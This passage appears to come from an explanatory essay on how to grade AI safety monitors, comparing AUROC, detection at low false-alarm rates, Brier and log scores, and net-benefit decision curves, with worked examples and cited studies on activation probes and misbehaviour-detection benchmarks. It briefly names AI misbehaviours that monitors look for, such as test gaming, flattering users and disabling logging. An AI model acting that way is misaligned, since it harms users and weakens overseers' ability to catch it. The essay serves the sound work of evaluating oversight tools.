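The broad monitor's regret is 0.0011 at its lower threshold and 0.0092 at its upper one, for a weighted average of 0.00198. Dividing by 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 gives 0.10, so AUROC is 0.90, as expected. But 89% of the weight in the broad monitor's average is on a threshold where a miss is as bad as 891 false alarms. In the narrow monitor's average, 99% of the weight is on a threshold where a miss is as bad as 198 false alarms. A deleted database does the same harm whichever monitor missed the deletion. Hand likens comparing monitors this way to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

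If one monitor's ROC curve were always above the others, none of this would change the winner. Hand expects curves to cross in many practical comparisons, because people tend to compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues that compared several classifiers on ten standard datasets. Only one dataset had a classifier that was best across the whole curve.

Hand's replacement, the H measure, averages regret over a fixed distribution of costs that is the same for every classifier. Someone who roughly knows the costs should supply the distribution. For everyone else, Hand suggests the Beta(2,2) distribution, a bell-like curve that peaks where the two errors are equally bad, and admits that the choice is partly arbitrary. It's a poor default for AI monitors. An operator looking for rare and serious harm will probably use a threshold below 5%, where a miss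 is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but less than 1% of the distribution's weight falls in that range.

### The reply from Flach and colleagues

Hand's result assumes that operators always choose the best threshold for their costs. In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) consider this assumption far too optimistic. Many users have never seen a ROC curve, and the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on another.

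They drop the assumption and draw two things separately. The costs come from a uniform distribution, so every threshold probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The cut-off that the operator actually uses is the score of a randomly chosen case. The expected loss then falls in a straight line as AUROC rises, and the distribution of costs is the same for every monitor. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the expected loss is

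(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4.

Even a perfect ranking loses 1/4, because the operator's cut-off has nothing to do with the costs.

This answers the charge of incoherence, but it makes the odd assumption that someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm is as likely to use any given cut-off as someone who thinks the two are equally bad. That may be a fair model of a careless user, but it doesn't help a company that has worked out how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and wants the monitor that suits that ratio.

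A later paper, *Threshold choice methods*, helps explain the disagreement. It works out the expected loss for several ways of setting a threshold, assuming uniformly distributed costs. The relevant measure is AUROC when an operator decides what share of cases to flag, and the Brier score when the operator reads the threshold directly off the probability scale.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos went on to show that this criticism of AUROC doesn't depend on costs. Even if the aim is only to classify as many cases correctly as possible, AUROC still averages over thresholds drawn from each classifier's own scores. They allow an exception for screening, where a team can investigate only a certain share of cases. Whether a run with a 91% risk is investigated then depends on which other runs came in, so the right threshold does differ between monitors.

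The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Flach and colleagues say that Hand's criticism doesn't apply to the ordinary reading of AUROC, as the chance that a harmful case scores higher than a harmless one. His criticism does undermine using AUROC to choose a monitor whose alarms depend on a fixed level of risk, and their reply justifies that use only for operators who ignore their own costs.

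### Detection at a low false-alarm rate

Many people who build monitors grade only one part of the ranking. They fix a low false-alarm rate, often 1%, and report the detection rate at that rate of false alarms. This keeps most of AUROC's conveniences, since the tester still doesn't need calibrated scores or a base rate.

Part of the argument for this comes from research on privacy attacks, which try to work out whether a particular person's data went into training a model. An attack that identifies 1 person in 1,000 with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUROC of 0.5005, barely above chance, yet it is a serious breach for the people it exposes. An attack that does very slightly better than guessing on everybody can have the same AUROC and be close to useless. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the first attack detects 0.1% of the people in the training data, a hundred times what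 guessing would achieve, while the second detects almost nobody.

The same reasoning applies to monitors, because harmless runs far outnumber harmful ones. With a million harmless runs a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms a day. Privacy researchers also plot ROC curves on logarithmic scales, which spread out the region where false alarms are rare, to compare attacks at much lower false-alarm rates.

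The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, also gives the practice some theoretical support. It shows how a monitor can detect as many harmful cases as possible within a limit on false alarms. The monitor divides each kind of case's share of the harmful cases by its share of the harmless ones, then raises alarms on the kinds with the highest ratios until it reaches the limit.

Suppose 40% of harmful runs and 0.5% of harmless runs switch off logging, a ratio of 80. Another 30% of harmful runs and 3% of harmless runs open a password file, a ratio of 10. An operator who can accept false alarms on 0.5% of harmless runs should flag only the runs that switch off logging, which will detect 40% of harmful runs. An operator who can accept false alarms on 3.5% should flag both kinds, which will detect 70%.

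The likelihood ratio rises with the probability of harm, so scores that matched the true probabilities would rank runs in the best possible order for every limit on false alarms. Real scores only approximate that order. One monitor may be closer to it among the most suspicious runs and another among moderately suspicious ones, in which case their ROC curves cross. The Neyman-Pearson lemma is a good reason to care about ranking, but it assumes that the limit on false alarms has already been set.

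That limit is hard to set. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the narrow monitor detects about 50% of harmful runs and the broad one 9%, so the narrow one is much better. But an operator who reviews every run with at least a 1% *probability of harm* regards a miss as 99 times as bad as a wasted review. That operator should choose the broad monitor and accept false alarms on 10% of harmless runs to get its benefit, because keeping the false-alarm rate low would miss too many harmful runs.

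The figure also leaves out the base rate. A monitor that detects 60% of harmful runs and flags 1% of harmless ones raises about 1.65 false alarms for every true one if 1 run in 100 is harmful. If only 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, it raises about 167, and its alarms are worth acting on only for someone who considers a miss at least 167 times as bad as a false alarm.

Partial AUROC is a compromise between using one point on the curve and using the whole curve. It averages the detection rate over a chosen range of false-alarm rates, and Hand traces it to a 1989 paper by McClish. Over false-alarm rates from 0 to 1%, the average is about 48% for the narrow monitor and 4.5% for the broad one. Partial AUROC uses more of the data than a single point does, but as with a single point, readers need to know who picked the range and why.

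Van Calster and colleagues reject partial AUROC, arguing that a requirement such as "at least 90% sensitivity" (detection) can imply very different views of how bad a miss is, depending on the base rate and the false-alarm rate. Flores and colleagues add that there is no obvious reason to weight every false-alarm rate within the range equally. Both objections are fair, but they matter less when the limit reflects a real constraint, for example when users will abandon a tool that wrongly blocks more than 1% of their requests.

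A matched false-alarm rate is also the fairest way to compare a monitor with something that has only one setting. Mishra and colleagues tested, on 15 models, whether monitors that read a model's activations catch harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Otherwise, a monitor could look better just by flagging more. Monitors reading the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. Some of the gain was an artefact, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases and missed refusals worded differently.

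### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Real monitors rank differently by AUROC than by performance at a low false-alarm rate. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and labelled the test data as high or low stakes. The test data came from six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The researchers removed ambiguous conversations and balanced each test set evenly between high and low stakes.

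The researchers compared the probes with text monitors made from Llama and Gemma language models of various sizes. They *prompted* some of the models, or asked them for a judgment, and *fine-tuned* others, or trained them further on the conversations used to train the probes.

The two largest prompted models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average AUROC. The best probes were next, with averages above 0.91, ahead of a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, both versions of Gemma-3-12B and all the smallest models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the prompted Llama-3.1-8B ranked above the probes. At that rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor detected 55%.

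The second comparison uses much less data. The smallest test set has 86 conversations, about 43 of them low-stakes, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows less than half a false alarm, which in practice means none. Three of the other test sets have between 270 and 370 low-stakes conversations each, and the result on each set depends on the three or four of these that score highest. AUROC is more stable because it uses every conversation, which is an advantage when test sets are small.

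All the figures probably also overstate performance somewhat. Real traffic contains the ambiguous conversations that the researchers removed, and GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe can score well by learning how GPT-4o tends to label. The best probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers took out the word "emergency".

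McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using the probes as a first filter instead. A probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a text monitor, so it can check every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to a language model for a closer check. A false alarm then leads to one extra check and doesn't block anyone.

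In the threshold formula, *C* has fallen sharply, so the threshold should fall too. The researchers suggest that false-alarm rates of 20% to 40% could be reasonable for a first filter. At 30%, the probe would send 300,000 of every million harmless conversations to the second monitor. That is too many for any team of human reviewers to read, but the second monitor would cost about 70% less to run than if it read every conversation. The probe's detection rate at 30% now matters most, because the second monitor never checks the conversations that the probe lets through. The detection rate at 1% hardly matters, and AUROC, which covers the whole curve, becomes the better guide of the two.

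Their two-stage experiments support this use, though the routing was different. They sent on the conversations closest to the middle of the probe's scores, then averaged the two monitors' scores. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B read only 40% of the conversations and the probe covered the rest, the average AUROC was the same as when the Llama model read them all. The researchers would not use that routing rule in a real system, where the filter should pass on whatever looks high-stakes. They point to Hua and colleagues, who use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to combine several monitors within a fixed budget.

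### Other measures that leave out the base rate

Some monitors give only a verdict, so they have no ROC curve to measure. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of this kind. Its 3,010 examples form 1,505 pairs, each containing one response with misbehaviour and one without. The misbehaviour ranges from writing insecure code to flattering the user and gaming the test. The paper reports the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Models with fewer misses generally had more false alarms.

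Reporting the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately is honest, but it often doesn't show which model is better. If one model misses less and another raises fewer false alarms, the first may be better at detecting misbehaviour or may just have a lower threshold for flagging it, and we can't tell which from a single verdict per example.

Guan and colleagues combined the two rates into one number, the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that pass. *CoT monitorability*, a blog post, explains that they wanted to measure how easily a monitor can spot misbehaviour in a model's written-out reasoning, regardless of how often the model misbehaves. The F1 score, a common alternative, depends on that base rate. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of misbehaviour in two models, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in both. If one model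 misbehaves 90% of the time and the other 1% of the time, the F1 score is about 0.99 for the first and 0.66 for the second, so the better-behaved model would wrongly look harder to monitor. The geometric mean is 0.99 for both.

That is a good reason to leave out the base rate when comparing models, but leaving it out when comparing monitors causes the same problem as AUROC. *CoT monitorability* gives the example of a monitor that detects 64% of misbehaviour with no false alarms and another that detects 80% with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Both have a geometric mean of 0.8. Among 10,000 runs of which 100 are harmful, the second catches 16 more harmful runs and raises 1,980 false alarms, or about 124 for each extra catch. If 1,000 of the runs were harmful, it would catch 160 more and raise 1,800 false alarms, or about 11 for each extra catch. An operator who considers a miss 50 times as bad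 as a false alarm should choose the first monitor when 100 runs are harmful and the second when 1,000 are, but their geometric means are equal in both cases.

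## The case for proper scoring rules

Like a weather service, a company that supplies a monitor often has customers with different needs. One customer may run a coding agent on a test machine that can be rebuilt in minutes, while another runs the same agent on a live payroll database, so no single threshold suits both. Defenders of proper scoring rules therefore want testers to grade the probability the monitor reports, using a score that gives nobody a reason to exaggerate.

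### Probabilities before verdicts

*In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018), a guest post on biostatistician Frank Harrell's website that builds on his essays, argues that a yes-or-no classification is already a decision because it combines a probability with somebody's judgment of how bad each kind of error is. Everyone who uses the classification has to accept that judgment, usually without knowing what it is.

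The post also objects to grading models by their detection and false-alarm rates, because these give the chance of an alarm when we already know whether a case is harmful, while a reviewer looking at an alarm needs the chance that the case is harmful. It accepts classification where the input makes the right answer nearly certain, as in reading printed characters.

Methods that lead to the same verdict can give very different probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares ways of combining two assessments of the same question, such as those from two language models acting as judges. Suppose one gives 30% and the other 80%. Averaging them gives 55%, which is right if one of two equally likely readings of the evidence applies. Multiplying their odds gives 63%, which is right if the two rest on independent evidence and the starting probability was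 50%. If the figures are instead the chances of two independent events, either of which would cause the harm, the answer is 86%. All three results are above an alarm threshold of 50%, so a test of verdicts at that threshold can't tell the methods apart.

A yes-or-no verdict can be enough when the same company weighs the harm of false alarms against that of missed risks and decides what happens after an alarm, as Anthropic does with its classifier for Claude Code. But if Anthropic changed that weighting, it would have to rewrite the classifier's instructions or retrain it, while an operator with probabilities would only have to move a threshold.

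### Why an honest report scores best

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score as proper if a forecaster can't improve its expected score by reporting anything other than its true belief, and as *strictly* proper if any other report makes its expected score worse.

The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Suppose an event has probability *q* and the forecaster reports *p*. With probability *q* the event happens and the squared error is (1 − *p*)². Otherwise the squared error is *p*². The expected score is therefore

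*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the reported probability. The term before it is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest only when the reported probability equals the true one.

A forecaster who believes that an incident has a 2% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.0196 if they report 2%. Reporting 10% to get people's attention raises the expected score to 0.0260, which is worse. Rounding down to 0 raises it only to 0.0200.

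Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. The absolute error, |*p* − *y*|, has an expected value of *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 0 whenever *q* is below a half. A forecaster graded on it gets the best expected score by reporting 0 for every harm that is less likely than not. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. Someone who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn, while someone who gives each colour a probability of 0, which is absurd, has a lower total of 1.

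Developers decide how to scale a probe's scores, so a scoring rule can reward them for distorting those scores even though the probe itself has no beliefs to misreport. If a customer graded monitors by absolute error, the developers would get the best grade by lowering every score below 50% to 0, and operators with low thresholds would lose the information they need.

### The log score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better. The expected score is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and setting its slope to zero gives *p* = *q*, so the log score is strictly proper too.

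The two scores treat confident mistakes very differently. Here is what each gives for a single run that turns out to be harmful:

| Probability given to the harmful run | Squared error | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

Once the probability a monitor gives to a harmful run is below about 10%, lowering it further hardly changes the squared error, but the log score keeps rising by about 2.3 for every tenfold cut. If a monitor scores 10,000 runs and gives a probability of 0 to one that is harmful, its average log score is infinite, however good the other 9,999 probabilities were.

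An operator who might leave runs unreviewed at a predicted risk of 0.01% but not at 1% has reason to want a score that is sensitive to the difference. However, with such a score, one mislabelled case can decide a comparison between two otherwise similar monitors.

The choice of proper score can change which forecast ranks higher. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the Brier and log scores ranked two of their solar-flare forecasts in opposite orders, and they see no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score to another. Propriety alone can't settle the choice, since under both scores forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

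### Murphy's three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts, one of which measures calibration error. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives the split in two steps.

First, group the cases by stated probability. If a group has a stated probability of *pₖ* and an observed frequency of harm of *oₖ*, its average squared error is (*pₖ* − *oₖ*)² + *oₖ*(1 − *oₖ*), by the same algebra as in the proof above. Second, average over all cases. The average of *oₖ*(1 − *oₖ*) equals π(1 − π) minus the average of (*oₖ* − π)², where π is the base rate. This gives

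Brier score = π(1 − π) − average of (*oₖ* − π)² + average of (*pₖ* − *oₖ*)².

The first part, *uncertainty*, depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every monitor tested on the same cases. The second, *resolution*, measures how far the observed frequencies in the groups differ from the base rate, and higher resolution is better. The third is the *calibration error*, which Murphy called reliability.

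For the broad and narrow monitors, with 100 harmful runs in 10,000, the parts are:

| | Broad, calibrated | Broad, overstated | Narrow, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.00990 | 0.00990 | 0.00990 |
| − Resolution | 0.00065 | 0.00065 | 0.00409 |
| + Calibration error | 0 | 0.07235 | 0 |
| = Brier score | 0.00925 | 0.08160 | 0.00581 |

Overstating the broad monitor's probabilities adds a large calibration error but doesn't change its resolution. The gap between the calibrated broad monitor and the narrow one comes entirely from resolution.

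Resolution is similar to discrimination, but it ignores direction, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. A monitor that gave 0 to every harmful run and 1 to every harmless one would have the highest possible resolution, because grouping runs by score would separate the harmful from the harmless perfectly. But its AUROC would be 0, and its calibration error would be 1, the worst possible.

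The parts of the Brier score are also harder to estimate than the total. A probe may give thousands of different scores, so a tester has to sort them into bins, and the results depend on which bins the tester chooses. Small samples add a bias, because chance differences between bins look like real ones. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated 100 sets of 250 forecasts for which he knew the true values. The usual estimate of resolution was too high by 0.0032 on average, about a tenth of the true value of 0.0292. A published correction removed most of that bias. The Brier score itself needs no bins, so it avoids these problems.

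### Why scores for rare harms look so good

When harm is rare, even a monitor that detects nothing can get a low Brier score, because nearly every case is easy and adds almost nothing to the total. Scores of 0.0058 and 0.0092 are less impressive than they sound, since a monitor that gave every run a probability of 0 would score 0.0100 on the same runs. If only 1 run in 10,000 were harmful, that monitor would score 0.0001. In the breast-cancer comparison by Flores and colleagues, three of the four models had the same Brier score to four decimal places, 0.0263.

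The natural yardstick is a constant forecast of the base rate, which requires no monitor. It has no resolution and no calibration error, so its Brier score is the uncertainty term, π(1 − π). The *Brier skill score* measures the improvement on it:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π)).

A perfect monitor has a skill of 100%, and the constant forecast has a skill of 0%. With a base rate of 20%, for example, the constant forecast scores 0.16, so a monitor that scores 0.10 has a skill of 37.5%. The broad monitor's skill is about 7% and the narrow one's is 41%.

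A forecaster can have negative skill even when most of its probabilities are correct. In Siegert's simulation, an event has a true probability of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, each equally often. The forecaster reports the true probability in the first five cases but says 100% when it is 55%. Its calibration error (0.034) exceeds its resolution (0.029), so it scores worse than a forecaster that always says 30%.

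When harmful runs are rare, comparing Brier scores with the base rate barely penalizes a monitor that always answers 0. If 1% of runs are harmful, its skill is about −1%, while always answering 1% has a skill of 0. The log score separates the two, because answering 0 incurs an infinite penalty as soon as one harmful run occurs.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, because the outcomes affect the reference score as well as the forecast's score. Murphy showed that for the Brier score, the gain from exploiting this shrinks towards zero as the number of forecasts grows, though it could still matter for a forecaster with thirty questions. Gneiting and Raftery also advise caution in comparing scores from different sets of cases, since one set may be harder to predict. On a single set, the skill score and the raw Brier score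 always rank monitors in the same order.

### An average over all thresholds

A second justification for proper scores, separate from encouraging honest forecasts, is that each one averages the regret that operators with different thresholds would suffer if they acted on the stated probabilities.

Take the same scaled costs as in the derivation for AUROC, *t* for a false alarm and 1 − *t* for a miss. An operator acts when the stated probability *p* is at least *t*. If the run is harmful, the operators who lose are those with thresholds above *p*, and each loses 1 − *t*. If every threshold from 0 to 1 counts equally, their average loss is

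∫ₚ¹ (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *p*)² / 2.

If the run is harmless, the operators with thresholds up to *p* raise a false alarm and lose *t* each, for an average of

∫₀ᵖ *t* d*t* = *p*² / 2.

Both results are half the squared error, so the Brier score, which averages the squared error over all the runs, is twice the average regret. For example, the narrow monitor has an average regret of 0.0029 and a Brier score of 0.0058. A skill of 41% therefore means that the monitor removes 41% of the average regret that operators would have if they knew only the base rate.

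Published versions of this result differ by factors of two. Flores and colleagues state in their main text that the Brier score equals the average regret, but the proof in their appendix gives twice the average regret. In *Threshold choice methods* the equality is exact because the two costs add up to 2 instead of 1. Gneiting and Raftery add the squared errors for the event and for its opposite, which doubles the Brier score. These differences don't change which monitor scores best, but they matter when converting a score into money.

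The same calculation gives the log score if each threshold is weighted by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) instead. For a harmful run, the average becomes the integral of 1/*t* from *p* to 1, which is −ln *p*. For a harmless run, it becomes the integral of 1/(1 − *t*) from 0 to *p*, which is −ln(1 − *p*).

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits this way of writing proper scores to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and its general form to Schervish in 1989. Any set of weights gives a proper score, because acting on the true probability is the best policy at every threshold and therefore on average. By Schervish's theorem, every proper score can be written this way, apart from some technical exceptions. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes such a score as the value of a belief to someone who will face a yes-or-no decision but doesn't yet know which one.

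Levinstein argues for choosing a proper score whose weights on decision thresholds reflect the decisions a person expects to face and how much is at stake in each. Whether a house has a 1% or a 0.01% chance of burning down makes a large difference to what insurance is worth, so low thresholds deserve a lot of weight. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million would hardly change what the owner does, so even the log score isn't a perfect fit.

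### Whose costs the average represents

The Brier score is the right average for someone who has no idea of the costs and treats every threshold as equally likely. It is a poor one for an operator who knows that misses are far worse than false alarms:

| Threshold probability | A miss is as bad as | Share of the Brier score's weight | Weight in the log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 99 to 999 false alarms | 0.9% | 2.3 |
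| 1% to 10% | 9 to 99 false alarms | 9% | 2.4 |
| 10% to 50% | 1 to 9 false alarms | 40% | 2.2 |

Almost all of the other half of the Brier score's weight is on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. An operator who thinks a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm will only use thresholds up to 5%, so 95% of the weight is on thresholds they would never use. For this reason, some defenders of net benefit say the Brier score misranks medical tests, and Flores and colleagues offer a version restricted to a plausible range of thresholds.

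The log score gives roughly equal weight to each of the three ranges (its weights have no finite total, so they can't be expressed as shares). With the log score, the broad monitor improves on the constant 1% forecast by 31% and the narrow one by 39%, compared with 7% and 41% with the Brier score. The broad monitor does much better with the log score because its strength is at low thresholds. It still scores worse than the narrow one, even though an operator who sends runs to review at a 1% threshold should choose it.

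The right way to average over thresholds also depends on what evaluators mean when they say they don't know how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Someone who considers every threshold from 0 to 100% equally likely should use the Brier score. Someone who thinks a miss could be one, ten, a hundred or a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, with no reason to favour any of these, should use something closer to the log score.

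The Brier score's average over thresholds also assumes that the loss from an unprevented harm is fixed and that the cost of acting varies between operators. That suits growers deciding whether to pay for frost protection. Review teams often face the opposite, because each review costs about the same while the possible harms range from a lost file to a stolen database. If the cost of a false alarm were fixed instead, an even average over thresholds would give regret at a 1% threshold fifty times as much weight, relative to regret at 50%, as the Brier score does.

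The average also assumes that operators take the stated probabilities at face value. *Threshold choice methods* compares a model that ranks well but has poor probabilities (AUROC 0.79, Brier score 0.33) with one that ranks worse but has better probabilities (AUROC 0.67, Brier score 0.24). The model with the better Brier score had the lower expected loss for operators who read their threshold off the probability scale (0.231 versus 0.328), but the higher expected loss for those who used only the ranking and let their costs decide what share of cases to flag (0.248 versus 0.188).

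### When decisions are independent

Flores and colleagues turn these results into a rule for choosing a measure. The choice depends on whether each case gets its own decision or the cases compete for a fixed number of places, and on whether the threshold, or the number of places, is known when someone picks the model.

| | Each case decided separately | Cases compete for places |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number of places uncertain | Brier score or log score | AUROC |
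| Threshold or number of places known | Net benefit | Harmful cases found within the limit |

Their main argument for scoring rules is that most real uses fall in the top left cell. Doctors, for example, can treat one patient without denying treatment to another, and they disagree about how high a risk justifies treatment. Accuracy is a special case of the bottom left cell in which a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and they rarely are when the harm is serious.

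They also argue that a scoring rule puts ranking and calibration on one scale. A tester who reports an AUROC and a separate calibration error has no principled way to weigh one against the other. In their breast-cancer data, one model had a lower AUROC than another (0.574 against 0.606) but a marginally better log score (0.155 against 0.156). Splitting the log scores into ranking and calibration components showed that the first model's better calibration slightly outweighed its worse ranking.

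The evidence that most decisions fall in the top left cell is weak. In the conference survey by Flores and colleagues, a language model's output suggested that the decisions were overwhelmingly independent, but the researchers left that finding out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning than the rest of the survey. The survey also doesn't show how uncertain the thresholds were.

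For AI monitors, the argument is strongest when a supplier sells to many customers or a forecaster publishes a probability for anyone to use, though grading forecasters on real questions about rare harms has its own difficulties. It is weaker for a company that runs its own monitor and has already decided to review runs at 1% and halt them at 30%, because those known thresholds put the company in the bottom left cell.

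## The case for net benefit

A company that reviews runs at 1% and halts them at 30% can compare monitors at those two thresholds and ignore the rest. Doctors seldom agree on one threshold, but they can usually rule out most of the scale. *Decision curve analysis* (2006), by Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin, introduced a method that uses the remaining range. Researchers plot net benefit across the thresholds that a reasonable person might hold. A model is worth using only if it does better in that range than both treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and Elkin wanted a method that accounted for the consequences of errors but needed only predictions and outcomes as data.

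### Choosing the range

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, show how a urologist might set a range of risk thresholds for prostate biopsy after a worrying blood test. The urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. Some colleagues would biopsy at 6% or 7%. Nobody should at less than 5%, because that is roughly the rate of aggressive cancer among all 70-year-old men, and about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. A patient who dislikes medical procedures might hold out until 15%, but few would refuse at more than 20%. The urologist can therefore set the range at 5% to 20% without deciding which threshold is correct.

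Their example has 100 men, 25 of whom have aggressive cancer. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, including 22 with the cancer. Compared with a biopsy for everyone, relying on the marker avoids 25 needless biopsies but misses three cancers. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit of a biopsy for everyone is 0.25 − 0.75/9 = 0.167, and that of the marker is 0.22 − 0.50/9 = 0.164, so relying on the marker is slightly worse. At 20%, the marker is clearly better, with a net benefit of 0.095 against 0.063. The two policies are equally good at a threshold of about 11%, where one missed cancer is as bad as 8.3 needless biopsies.

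### Reading the curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. The line for acting on nothing is flat at zero. The line for acting on everything starts at the base rate and falls, crossing zero where the threshold equals the base rate. A perfect monitor's line would be flat at the base rate. Readers look for the highest line at the thresholds they could accept.

Of the two invented monitors, the broad one has a higher net benefit than either policy without a monitor at thresholds between 0.11% and 8.33%, and the narrow one does between 0.50% and 83.3%. Outside its range, each monitor raises an alarm on everything or on nothing, so the operator could do without it.

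Real models can fail to improve on simply acting on every case. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two models that predict the result of a prostate biopsy. One had the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, so it was unclear which to prefer. The decision curve showed that neither was better than a biopsy for every man with a raised blood test unless the risk threshold for a biopsy was above 30%, and few men would wait for a risk that high.

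When the current practice is to act on everything, it can be easier to express a model's benefit as the number of needless actions it avoids. That number, per case, is the model's gain in net benefit over acting on everything, multiplied by (1 − *t*)/*t*. In a made-up study from the same paper, the model has a net benefit of 0.1674 at a 10% threshold, compared with 0.1574 for giving everyone a biopsy. The gain of 0.0100 is equivalent to nine fewer needless biopsies per 100 men, with no extra cancers missed.

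Some researchers misread the curves by using them to choose a threshold. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues give the example of a study that finds a model superior between 30% and 40% and concludes that patients should act at a risk of 30% to 40%. The reasonable thresholds have to be determined first, from the relative harm of the errors. The curve then shows whether the model is worth using at those thresholds.

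In principle any gain in net benefit is worth having, but the basic formula leaves out the cost of running the monitor. Vickers and Elkin's method can include it. Investigators decide the most cases they would test to find one true case if the test were perfect, then subtract 1 divided by that number from the net benefit at every threshold. A company willing to scan at most 10,000 runs with a perfect monitor to catch one harmful run would subtract 0.0001. The company might accept far more runs, and so subtract far less, for a probe that reuses existing activations than for a text monitor that doubles the cost.

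*Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* (2022), a post on Harrell's website, makes the same judgment informally. At a 15% threshold, adding cholesterol to a heart-disease model avoids one invasive procedure per 300 or so patients. That is probably worth 300 cheap blood tests but not 300 MRI scans.

### Two tests with the same AUROC

The best-known attack on the Brier score from this camp is by Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. They imagine a disease that is fatal if missed but easy to cure with a fairly harmless treatment, and that 20% of patients have. Two tests are available, and each is the mirror image of the other:

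| | Specific test | Sensitive test | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.500 |
| Brier score | 0.1169 | 0.1386 | 0.8000 |
| Net benefit at 5% | 0.0979 | 0.1689 | 0.1579 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.0956 | 0.1456 | 0.1111 |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0 |

Any doctor in this situation would want the sensitive test. AUROC doesn't distinguish between the two tests, and the Brier score ranks the specific test higher because most patients are healthy. Net benefit is higher for the sensitive test at thresholds of 5% and 10%. At those thresholds, the specific test also has a lower net benefit than treating everyone without a test. Treating everyone has a terrible Brier score because it amounts to assigning every patient a risk of 100%.

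The two tests tie at a threshold of 20% in the table because, per 100 patients, the sensitive test catches nine more cases and raises 36 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch. At that threshold, a miss counts as four times as bad as a false alarm. The sensitive test is better at lower thresholds, where a miss counts for more, and the specific test is better at higher ones. The Brier score averages over all thresholds, most of which are above 20%.

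The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the net benefit figures assume that doctors treat only patients who test positive, while the Brier scores in the table are based on the true frequency of disease among patients with each result. Among patients who test negative on the specific test, 11.6% have the disease. A doctor with a 5% threshold who knew this would treat them too, and so would treat everyone, for a net benefit of 0.1579 instead of 0.0979. The sensitive test would still have the higher net benefit, but by much less. If a positive result instead counts as a probability of 1 and a negative one as 0, the Brier scores are 0.14 for the specific test and 0.41 for the sensitive one, which favors the specific test by far more than the scores in the table do.

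Assel and colleagues take a model with an AUROC of 0.75 and distort its probabilities in two ways. One version multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.7, so a 20% risk becomes 40%, and the other divides the odds by the same amount, so a 20% risk becomes 8%. The version that understates risk has the better Brier score, at 0.154 against 0.171. But overstating risk is safer when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and the version that overstates it has the higher net benefit at thresholds of 5% (0.158 against 0.148), 10% and, barely, 20%.

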